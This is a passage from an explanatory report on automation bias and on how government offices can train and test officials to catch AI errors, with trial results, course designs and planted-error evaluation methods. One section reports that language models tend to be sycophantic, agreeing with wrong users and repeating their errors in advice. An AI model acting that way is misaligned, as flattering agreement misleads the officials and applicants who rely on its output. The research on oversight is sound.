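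The main reply to Green is that governments can test whether oversight works instead of assuming it does. Walter wants an empirical test for every high-risk use. The article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and proposes compulsory randomised trials before a system is used, as part of the checks that the EU already requires. If people can't prevent a system's biases in the trial, the agency should not introduce it in that form.

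In the benefits office, a trial could give the same closed files to three groups: officials without AI, officials with working AI, and officials with AI that contains known faults. If officials with faulty AI made many more wrong decisions than officials without it, the office could not honestly call its officials a safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cautions that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle human oversight requirements. It is much harder for an inspector to establish that an official "remains aware" of her tendency to trust the machine than to confirm that a stop button exists.

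Like his critics, Green wants agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. But he would then put the agency's case to the public for approval, because a trial can't settle every question. Even if one showed that officials catch 80% of a risk score's mistakes, it wouldn't establish that a government ought to score people who apply for help with their rent, or keep the criteria secret from them.

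A trial before launch would also test officials while they are still wary of the new system. If automation bias grows over months of reliable service, as it seems to have done in aviation, the result could be out of date within a year, and the agency would need to repeat the test on staff who have stopped expecting errors. The agency should also decide before the trial which results would make it withdraw the system. If no result would lead to withdrawal, the trial would cost more and still give the false comfort that Green objects to.

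## What trials of training have found

An agency worried about automation bias will usually train its officials, if only because the rules already require it. To find out whether a course makes people catch more AI errors, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, so that the keenest or ablest don't all end up in the trained group. They would also have to count the wrong outputs that people catch, because an official can know a great deal about AI and still accept a bad summary. And they would have to test everyone again weeks or months later, because training is of little use to an office if its effect fades within two weeks.

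None of the studies described here did all of this, and none tested civil servants. Their participants were doctors, military cadets, students, schoolchildren and online volunteers, so it is safer for a government office to use their methods than to expect the same numerical results.

### Trained physicians who got wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of a paper in the journal NEJM AI, describes the trial. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT or ignore them.

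The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Three other physicians marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, it lowered scores by about 28 points on each case it affected. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors,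 reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

The trial measured the 14-point fall against a control group that received error-free ChatGPT advice. The preprint and NEJM Clinician both describe this group, and the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, specified it in advance. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, which summarizes a talk by Qazi, one of the researchers, mistakenly gives the fall as "relative to unassisted physicians".

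The mistake matters because a gap between misled and unassisted physicians would show that wrong advice is worse than none, while the actual 14-point gap also includes the effect of missing out on help. Some physicians presumably followed the wrong advice, but even one who rejected all of it had to solve three cases without the help the other group received. The gap therefore overstates automation bias to some extent.

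All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show what the course added. Without it, their 14-point loss might have been much larger or just the same. The trial does show that physicians could still make many mistakes after 20 hours of instruction that included practice in critical evaluation, which should worry any agency that treats a course certificate as proof of competent oversight.

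### Trials of access and of warning signals

According to the same talk summary, "a structured AI literacy intervention" raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The trial behind that figure didn't test a course either.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which all 60 participants were trained, then randomly assigned to use either a language model alongside ordinary reference sources or the ordinary sources alone. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after adjustment. Because both groups had the training, the difference measures how much access to the model helped trained physicians. Access might have helped untrained physicians just as much.

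The model working alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected some of its good answers, or their prompts may have produced worse ones. Either way, the training had not taught them to make full use of the model. The trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have noticed bad advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a change to what physicians see on the screen. The group gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers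 calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

Physicians who received the warning signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists at least ten hours of training on language models as a requirement for entering the trial. The result suggests that a warning at the moment of decision can help people who are still prone to automation bias after training. The trial didn't compare the warning with training, and the wide interval means the benefit could be very small.

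The traffic light would also miss some of the errors an office most needs to catch. In the invented benefits office, if the scanner drops every page after the fortieth, three more models reading the same forty pages would be unlikely to rate the summary badly. Officials would then see a reassuring colour beside a summary that omits the medical letters, and would be less likely to open the file than if they had seen no colour.

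### West Point cadets and the public

The most encouraging comparison is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups more alike, it kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. They had seven or ten seconds per picture. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues analysed the AI's advice on the easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer herself.

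Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9% of these trials compared with 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably contributed, though they say they can't prove it. Several other explanations fit just as well. West Point selects its students, who may already have been more careful when they arrived. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The public did the task in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had given many people first-hand experience of AI errors. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft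 doesn't depend on the year, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they also attribute some of the cadets' stronger AI background to the extra exposure since 2022.

The cadets were also much better at the task itself. In the practice round they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. The gap in following wrong advice persisted when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it. However, five practice pictures measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for those scores removes only part of its effect.

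Once the analysis took account of who was a cadet, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This counts against the idea that AI lessons protected the cadets, because if they had, people who knew more about AI would probably have done better. Military training in making decisions under pressure, or the kind of person who applies to West Point, might have mattered more.

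The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably weak evidence about algorithm aversion in either group, so their similarity does not show that training leaves it unchanged. The AI's advice was right in roughly half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, and Kahn and colleagues class 229 of those as rejections. That would mean cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, the measure counts everyone who kept their answer, including the many cadets who were already right and agreed with the AI.

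In the earlier survey that supplied the public group, automation bias among the 9,000 respondents followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, named after the finding that people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident. If officials are similar, a short course such as an hour's introduction to AI could leave some of them more trusting than before. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how one person changes as she learns.

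### Hearing about errors and meeting them

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues chose at random who received the instruction, which was only a paragraph long. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played human resources staff. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants picked five for each. In both tasks the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these planted errors only by opening an applicant's details.

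Everyone read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so checking was essential. Another group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they had to verify the dashboard's ratings and explain their reasoning afterwards.

Participants who had read about errors spent more time checking, clicked more and opened more pages. Those who had read about their responsibility did not check more, even though their instructions also told them to verify the ratings. This seems to conflict with the flight simulations in which accountability reduced automation bias. One possible reason is that people treat a reference to data protection law as a formality, whereas a statement that the system makes mistakes gives them something to look for.

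Across all participants, those who spent more time on the applicants' details, and clicked and viewed more pages, tended to pick a larger number of suitable applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so the correlation doesn't establish that a warning improves decisions. In their summary of the warned group, Kupfer and colleagues report that participants checked more and thought more highly of their own decisions, but don't mention better choices. The participants also began the task right after reading the instructions, whereas an official who reads the same paragraph on her first day may have forgotten it by the time she meets a wrong summary months later.

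Explaining automation bias to people may work better than only reminding them to verify a system. In the flight experiment where two-person crews did no better than individuals, some participants were taught what automation bias is and told to verify the system. Kupfer and colleagues report that these participants performed better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

Training can also let people experience a system's failures instead of only hearing about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control task. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. Kupfer and colleagues cite this and similar experiments as evidence that people who experience errors in training later rely less on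 the system.

The difference between warning officials about omissions and letting them miss one in practice makes sense. A caseworker who is told that AI summaries sometimes leave things out learns about the software. If she refuses a disability supplement in a practice case, and her trainer then shows her a medical letter on page 48 that the summary omitted, she also learns that an incomplete summary looked fine to her.

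This is probably the most promising idea in the research on training, but the evidence for it is old and indirect. The participants supervised a simulated plant, and a language model can fail in far more ways than the kind of aid they used. Someone trained on one case with a missing letter may become very good at looking for missing letters but no better at spotting a sister's wages. A trial with officials would also have to count how much correct advice they reject after such training.

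### Teaching people where a model fails

A course can also teach which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested this in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

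After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting where the model would fail. The average improvement was large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no untrained group, and seeing the same questions a second time might have helped even without the lesson. The researchers first tried online workers but got too many careless answers, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

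The lesson also made participants' predictions worse on some topics. Their accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Officials could easily make the same mistake. After a lesson on summaries that miss medical letters, an official might inspect every disability file but check the others less carefully, including one whose summary leaves out an eviction notice.

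Mozannar and colleagues had earlier tested the same kind of lesson and found that people answered no more questions correctly with the model's help. Both results can be true, because a person who learns that the model is bad at arithmetic will know not to trust its sums but will get the right answer only if she can do the sum herself. In the benefits office, a lesson about wrong income figures would do little to help the newcomers who multiplied weekly wages by four.

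Better models make this kind of teaching harder. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each required and looked for skills where a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would still get no warning of the rest. A course could lower the threshold to cover more skills, but it would then teach people to doubt the model on questions it usually gets right.

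A silent failure like the one in the benefits office has a clearer pattern, because every page after the fortieth is missing. But an office that knew about that fault would do better to get it fixed than to train officials to spot it, so this method mainly suits weaknesses that the supplier can't fix.

### Training against a model that agrees too readily

Language models tend to be sycophantic, which means they agree with users who are wrong. If an official asks whether a plumber seems to be hiding income, the model may list reasons to think so. This could make selective acceptance worse, because her suspicion would have partly shaped the advice that seems to confirm it.

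*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether training helps. Sixty online volunteers with little experience of chatbots ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then in a final ranking after discussing the items with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

Volunteers who started with more wrong items tended to get more wrong items in the assistant's advice, and the more of their errors it repeated, the worse their final ranking was.

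All the volunteers watched a short video on AI and sycophancy. Then 32 of them, chosen at random, learned specific defences, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The trial was properly randomised, but it compared one course with another, so it can't show whether either is better than no course.

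The special training made no detectable difference to the accuracy of final rankings, and the assistant kept repeating users' errors. The assistant did become less likely to put a user's wrong item in the same position (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73), but this change was not very useful, because a wrong item is still wrong when it moves from second place to fourth. With 60 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that AI literacy and better prompts may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

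One practical answer for a government office is to prevent officials from putting their suspicions into prompts. The case system in the benefits office does this by using the same prompt for every summary. An official who types her own questions into a general chatbot can still include her suspicions.

### A two-hour workshop, tested two days later

The most detailed study of how people behave after training took place in a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, who solved six science problems with help from a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. There they practised judging whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer, and asking again if it fell short. The workshop examples were unrelated to the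 science problems.

Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer. Pupils didn't know this, but they had the full problem on paper and could have noticed what was missing.

Those who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for non-attendees. They were also better at judging whether an answer was correct. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for non-attendees.

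The follow-up questions are encouraging because noticing that an answer is incomplete is close to what an official must do with a summary. However, the pupils had the whole problem in front of them, like an official who has already opened the file. The workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources, and the study didn't measure it.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables rather than at random, and nobody measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the trained group included only those who were present for both. If absent pupils tend to be weaker, their absence could explain some of the one-point difference in scores. It is less likely to explain why the trained pupils asked follow-up questions twice as often.

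Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier school study by Puppart and Aru, which found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. The French workshop may have done better because pupils practised on real answers, or because an incomplete answer is easier to notice than a confident wrong one. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

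Pupils rated their own abilities in a questionnaire about AI, which asked among other things whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their answers had no correlation with their scores (r = 0.01). An agency that judges a course by asking officials whether they now feel able to question AI may therefore learn nothing about whether they can do it.

This experiment tested people two days after training, the longest delay among the recent experiments on training itself. Much could fade over a longer gap, as the pilots' mental arithmetic did after four months away from flying. Unlike the pupils, officials may also read hundreds of accurate summaries between the course and the next serious error.

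| Study | Did chance decide who got which training? | Outcome | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 physicians, flawed advice (2025) | No, all had the same course; chance decided who got flawed advice | Reasoning scores 14 points lower with flawed advice | No untrained group |
| 60 physicians, with or without a model | No, all had training; chance decided who had the model | Scores 27.5 points higher with the model | Measures access to the model; no planted errors |
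| 72 physicians, warning signals (2026) | No, all had training; chance decided who saw the signals | Scores 7.6 points higher with the signals | Measures the signals; no untrained group |
| West Point cadets and the public (2026) | No, the groups already existed | Followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials against 9.0% | Selection, survey years and task skill all differ |
| Personnel selection, 93 people (2023) | Yes, by written instructions | More checking after a warning about errors | One paragraph of instruction; immediate test |
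| Process control (2008) | Compared meeting failures with hearing about them | More checking after meeting failures | Simulated plant; more checking may not mean better decisions |
| Error patterns, 20 people (2025) | No, before-and-after test | 18 of 20 better at predicting failures | No control group; same questions twice; worse on some subjects |
| Sycophancy, 60 people (2026) | Yes, between two kinds of training | Final accuracy unchanged; less exact copying of users' errors | No untrained group; no later test |
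| School workshop, 116 pupils (2026) | No, classes assigned by timetable | Twice as many follow-up questions; 11.4 against 10.3 out of 20 | Absent pupils left out; tested after two days |

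## Building a training course and testing its effect

Governments already train many officials in AI, mostly in short sessions on how to use it. An office that wants its staff to catch errors will probably have to build its own course around the tools its staff use, then test whether the course worked.

### What governments teach now

The theme of the UK civil service's yearly training campaign in 2025 was "AI for All". According to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing* (2025), all civil servants could take a 60-minute online course or their department's own version, with guided exercises, between October 2025 and February 2026. Departments then held their own talks and activities. One reason for the campaign was that only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to the UK Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025).

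The Canada School of Public Service offered several courses to federal officials at every level during its *Learning Week on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2026. These included a two-hour virtual class on using generative AI, a one-hour introduction and a 90-minute course on ethics.

Singapore has made AI literacy training compulsory for public officers. Its digital ministry, MDDI, launched a course for all officers in October 2025 on what AI can and can't do. A new training institute opened in September 2026 and will require officers to take an AI literacy module every year, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training*. The institute also offers three levels of further courses, and workshops in which officers build and test solutions to their own agencies' problems.

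US federal agencies can load the ready-made modules in OPM's *2026 AI Training* into their own training systems. Delaware offers state employees a self-paced course that takes about an hour and 45 minutes, according to CoastTV's *Delaware launches AI training for state employees*. The course covers the state's AI policy, practical uses and ways to manage risk.

| Programme | Length | Audience | Practical content | Published measure |
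|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI for All | 60 minutes, or a departmental version | All civil servants | Guided exercises, local activities | Share of tax authority staff who took the module |
| Canada: AI learning week | Courses of one to two hours | All federal public servants | Live class on using generative AI | Registrations |
| Singapore: new institute | Yearly module, plus optional courses | All public officers | Workshops on agencies' own problems | Officers trained |
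| US: Delaware | About 1 hour 45 minutes | State employees | Uses of AI, managing risk | Confidence, for a similar national programme |

### Using AI and checking it

Learning to use AI means learning what to ask it for and how to word the request, which is a different skill from checking the answer. Many courses touch on both, but they seem to spend most of their time on use.

The UK tax authority, HMRC, had trained 25,549 people to use Microsoft's Copilot, and about 8,700 of its 66,000 staff (13.2%) had taken the "AI for All" module. FinTech Intel's *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reported these figures, which a software company obtained through a freedom of information request. The Copilot training may well include advice on checking outputs, but its purpose is to get people using the product.

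Courses on risk don't necessarily teach officials to check AI outputs. InnovateUS, an American programme for public servants, divides its main course into "Using GenAI in Government" and "Understanding Risks and Building Resilience" (*At-your-own pace online courses*). The division is sensible, but an official can learn a lot about risk, such as not pasting personal data into a chatbot, without ever comparing an AI summary with the file it summarises.

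Some courses teach officials to check AI outputs. The Open Innovation Team's *Accelerating AI adoption in the Civil Service* describes two- to three-hour workshops in which UK teams try AI on their own tasks and discuss when to leave a decision to a person. The Open Innovation Team believes deskilling could be a major risk of AI in the civil service. In Canada, IOG's full-day *AI Workshop on Responsible Use for Real Work Products* teaches participants to use their own expertise to review and validate AI outputs.

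### Attendance, confidence and errors found

Attendance figures measure only how many people a course reached. In Canada, over 3,000 people registered for the learning week, according to the Government of Canada's *Learning together*. The UK's 2024 innovation campaign reached 39.2% of eligible civil servants, according to the Cabinet Office's *OBT2024 Evaluation*. A course open to everyone may therefore miss some of a manager's team.

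Confidence is easy to measure with a questionnaire. InnovateUS has trained 250,000 public servants, and Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* calls its confidence results encouraging but says the bigger question is whether the training affects everyday work. Confidence could even rise because officials trust a tool more and check it less. Among the French pupils who attended a chatbot workshop, self-rated ability did not correlate with results.

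Time saved has a similar weakness as a measure. In the UK's 2025 staff survey, 27% said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026), but that figure would also count officials who saved time by no longer reading the files.

None of these figures shows how many errors officials catch, which takes a test with planted errors.

### Choosing a role and collecting its errors

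A course on checking AI outputs works best for one role at a time, because different jobs involve different errors. A caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office needs to notice a missing medical letter, while a policy official who drafts briefings with a chatbot is more likely to come across a made-up quotation. This course is for the office's forty caseworkers.

The course's examples should come from the tool the officials use. Under its fallback plan, the office compares 20 randomly chosen summaries a day with the full files. If one in ten has a mistake that could change a decision, the training officer will have 30 examples after 15 working days. The random sample includes mistakes that nobody had noticed, which appeals and officials' reports would mostly miss, although they would supply examples faster.

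For each example of a wrong AI summary, the course designer removes identifying details and records the page that proves the summary wrong. She then sorts the errors by the check that would catch them. An official can catch a wrong income figure by opening the payslip, and can tell that the summary has confused two people by reading the name on it. To catch an omission, the official has to look at parts of the file that the summary doesn't mention. The designer needs to update the examples whenever the supplier changes the model, or officials will practise finding faults that the tool no longer has.

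### A day of training

| Part | Time | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | 2 hours | Decide two short closed applications without AI |
| Mixed summaries | 2 hours | Judge ten summaries, some of them wrong |
| Feedback | 1 hour | Compare their judgements with the files |
| Risk scores | 1 hour | Review two scores against case files |
| Escalation | 1 hour | Report a repeated fault and see the AI stopped |

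From the unaided cases, the trainer learns which officials can't yet do the work. An official who calculates monthly wages by multiplying weekly wages by four needs the worksheet before she can judge whether an AI's monthly figure is right. In a small decide-first procedure, officials decide each case, write down five facts that any summary of it should contain, and then read the AI's summary.

The ten summaries come from other files, each cut to about 20 pages so that a summary takes 12 minutes to check. Three are wrong, but the trainer doesn't reveal the number. If every summary were wrong, officials would learn to reject whatever they saw. Three in ten is still probably a higher error rate than they will see at work, so the trainer should tell them the tool's actual rate before they leave.

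Feedback comes after each batch of five, while officials still remember their reasons. If an official accepted a wrong summary or rejected a right one, the trainer opens the file at the page that shows the mistake. An official who missed a medical letter on page 18 should also learn what could have led her to it, perhaps a disability payment on a bank statement. Judging by the process-control experiment, this would probably help more than telling her to read more carefully.

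For the escalation practice, three officials get different files whose AI summaries all leave out the last few pages. Each could correct her own case without reporting the error. Under the office's plan, two confirmed omissions of the same kind in a day are enough to stop the AI, but the duty manager can't apply that rule unless officials report what they find. A useful report gives the case number, the missing fact, its page and the time, and takes about a minute to write. The real duty manager should take part so that officials see a report lead to a decision.

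If the office trains eight people a day for five days, it makes about 300 fewer decisions, which it could recover with ten days of 10% overtime. Two three-hour retests would bring each official's total time to 13 hours. According to FDA's *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, the civil service union FDA and the Fabian Society, a think tank, propose protecting at least 2.5% of working time for training. That is nearly 44 hours a year for an official who works 1,750 hours, so the 13 hours would fit easily.

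### Exercise: tracing the claims in a briefing

A course for policy officials could replace the session on risk scores with an exercise in checking a chatbot's draft of a short ministerial briefing on the housing allowance. Officials get the draft and its three sources, which are the office's annual statistics, its rulebook and an outside review. They have 30 minutes to number the claims, splitting any sentence that contains more than one, and to find the passage that supports each.

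| Claim in the draft | What the source shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applications rose 12% to 75,000 | Statistics: a rise from 67,000 to 75,000 | Correct |
| 2. Most applicants rent privately | Statistics: 46% do, the largest group | Wrong: not a majority |
| 3. The average decision takes nine working days | Statistics: nine working days | Correct |
| 4. The limit is ten working days | Rulebook: ten working days | Correct |
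| 5. The review called the scheme "highly effective" | Review: those words don't appear | Invented quotation |
| 6. A new form cut errors by a fifth | Review: errors fell by a fifth, but six extra checkers started the same month | Cause not established |

Half the claims are correct, so an official who rejects the whole draft does no better than one who accepts it all. The quotation is the easiest fault to find, because searching the review for two words takes a few seconds. Claim 6 is harder to judge, because the draft and the review contain the same figure and a hurried reader may check nothing else.

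Officials may ask the chatbot where a claim comes from, but they must then open the passage themselves, because a chatbot can invent a page number as well as a quotation.

Tracing the six claims won't reveal what the draft left out, so officials spend another ten minutes with only the sources, listing what the minister would need to know. The review found that disabled applicants wait 16 working days on average. The draft doesn't mention this, and its average of nine days, though accurate, suggests that the office is meeting its limit for everyone.

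### Exercise: reviewing a risk score

Caseworkers get two applications, one from a cleaner with a risk score of 82 and one from an office clerk with a score of 14. Before opening the files, they write down what evidence would justify a closer check.

The cleaner's wages change every week, she moved house in May, and her sister also uses her bank account. Any of these might have raised her score, but her payslips match the deposits in her account, a court order explains the move, and her sister's wages are clearly labelled. The August payslip is missing, so the right response is to ask for it. Nothing in the file supports an accusation of fraud, and the score is not evidence of anything she has done.

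The clerk's tenancy agreement gives his rent as £780 a month, but his bank statements show payments of £650. An official should ask him about the difference despite the low score. The trainer can record how long each official spends on the two files. Officials who spent three minutes on the clerk's file and twenty on the cleaner's will see how much the score influenced them.

Officials also need to know that a score of 82 out of 100 does not necessarily mean an 82% chance of an error. If 30 of last year's 100 applications with scores in the eighties contained an error, an official who checks similar applications properly can expect to find nothing wrong in about 70% of them. She would be mistaken to ignore the next high score for that reason.

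An office can plant an error in a score by calculating the score from a false input, such as an income of £180 a month for somebody who earns £1,800, and displaying the inputs beside it. An official can then find the mistake by checking the payslip. Giving an honest applicant a high score isn't enough to plant an error. If the supplier keeps the inputs secret, the office can still test whether officials find the relevant evidence in the file, but not whether they can tell a faulty score from a sound one.

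### Testing officials three months later

The benefits office could draw lots so that 20 officials take the course now and the other 20 wait. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy final evaluation report* describes a randomised trial with a waiting list that tested a UK government course on teaching evaluation methods. The trial measured participants' confidence, professional networks and knowledge. The benefits office would use the same design but count the errors officials find.

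Three months after the course, each of the 40 officials reviews 15 summaries of closed applications that they haven't seen before. Twelve summaries are correct, and three contain one planted error each: a wrong figure, a confusion between two people and an omission. In total, the 20 trained officials review 240 correct summaries and 60 with planted errors.

Suppose they find 45 of the 60, a detection rate of 75%. The simplest way to estimate a 95% confidence interval starts with the standard error, √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60), which is about 5.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 11 points on either side, or 64% to 86%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 63% to 84%.

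If the office had set a target of 80%, it couldn't conclude from this result that officials had fallen short. It would need nearly 290 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five points on either side. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater than the formula gives, because how careful an official is can affect whether she finds each of the three errors in her set.

Suppose the untrained group finds 33 of its 60 errors, or 55%. The difference is 20 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 37. This would be fairly good evidence that the course helps, but poor evidence of how much it helps. The untrained group can then take the course. A second retest after nine months would show whether the first group's performance had lasted, but there would no longer be an untrained group for comparison.

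The detection rate for each type of error may be more useful than the overall rate. If the trained group found 19 of the 20 wrong figures, 17 of the 20 confusions and only 9 of the 20 omissions, more practice with payslips would waste time. The office should instead teach officials to look for missing evidence, or change the summaries so that they list every document in the file.

Results for individuals are much less reliable. An official who finds two of the three errors in her test could have a true detection rate anywhere from 21% to 94%, so a ranking of staff based on such figures would mostly reflect luck.

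### Planting errors in daily work

Planted errors in ordinary work give a more realistic result than a test session, but the office has to protect applicants from them.

The safest way to test the course's effect is to put invented applications in the queue, so that no real person's claim depends on the outcome. The training officer can make them from closed files by changing the names, addresses and dates. If the office adds three a day, or one for every hundred real applications, it would have 60 results after 20 working days. The case system must block payments and letters for the invented applicants, and the office must remove them from its statistics and from any data that the supplier uses to improve the model.

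Altering the summary of a real application is riskier than using invented files, and an office should do it only if officials recognise invented files too easily. Evictions and other urgent cases must be exempt. The system should hold the decision until the person running the test has restored the correct summary and an official has decided again, all on the same day. Two people should keep the list of planted errors, so that no error stays in a file because one person is off sick.

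Staff need protection as well. The office should tell them that it plants errors and why, but not which ones. Only 29% of the 2,067 civil servants in the FDA survey said that anyone had consulted them about AI at work, and secret tests would be a bad way to begin consulting the rest. Individual results should stay as private as in an AI-off exercise and should not affect anyone's pay or lead to discipline.

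Planted errors can also interfere with reporting. An official who finds an odd summary may assume it is a test and ignore it, so officials should report every error as if it were real. The duty manager needs to know within minutes whether a reported error was planted. Otherwise, after two planted omissions in one day, she might switch off a system that is working properly.

### Counting correct outputs that officials reject

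An official who rejects everything will find every planted error. A test therefore has to count how many correct outputs officials wrongly reject. Suppose the 20 trained officials rejected 12 of their 240 correct summaries:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Correct summaries rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
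| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Trained officials | 75% | 5% | 70 points |

Statisticians call the last column Youden's index. Someone who rejects every AI output scores zero, so the index can help show when a course has mainly taught people to distrust the AI. If detection rose from 55% to 75% but wrongful rejections rose from 4% to 30%, the index would fall from 51 to 45.

Wrongful rejections would also take up much of the office's day. If 270 of its 300 daily summaries are correct and officials reject 30% of those, they will decide 81 applications by hand unnecessarily. At 49 extra minutes each, that adds 66 hours of work a day, a full day's work for more than nine officials. If they reject 5% of the correct summaries, it adds 11 hours.

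The index gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, but one may be more serious than the other. Rejecting a good summary wastes some of an official's time, while accepting one that omits a medical letter could lose a disabled tenant her supplement. The office should look at both error rates and decide how many wasted hours it will accept to prevent one wrong refusal.

### Why the override rate misleads

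Managers may use the override rate instead of a test because many systems record it automatically. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an official overrides 50 of the 1,000 at random.

She has a 5% chance of overriding each recommendation, so on average she catches 2.5 of the 50 errors and overturns 47.5 of the 950 correct recommendations. Her override rate matches the AI's 5% error rate, so a manager could easily think she was finding the errors. In fact, 47.5 errors remain and she has added 47.5 new ones, making 95 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if she had accepted everything.

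Officials as good as the trained group would look worse by this measure. With a detection rate of 75% and a wrongful rejection rate of 5%, they would reject 37.5 wrong recommendations and 47.5 correct ones out of 1,000 recommendations. Their override rate would be 8.5%, which is above the error rate. More than half of their rejections would be mistaken, but this does little harm if an official who rejects a recommendation then reads the full file before deciding. It is more serious if she simply reverses the recommendation.

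The override rate helps show where to look. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an official who decides 1,875 applications a year and never overrides anything accepts about 94 wrong ones. A sudden jump in the rate across the whole office might be an early sign of a silent failure. Neither figure measures how well officials are checking, so the next step should be to compare some decisions with the files.

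### What managers need to learn

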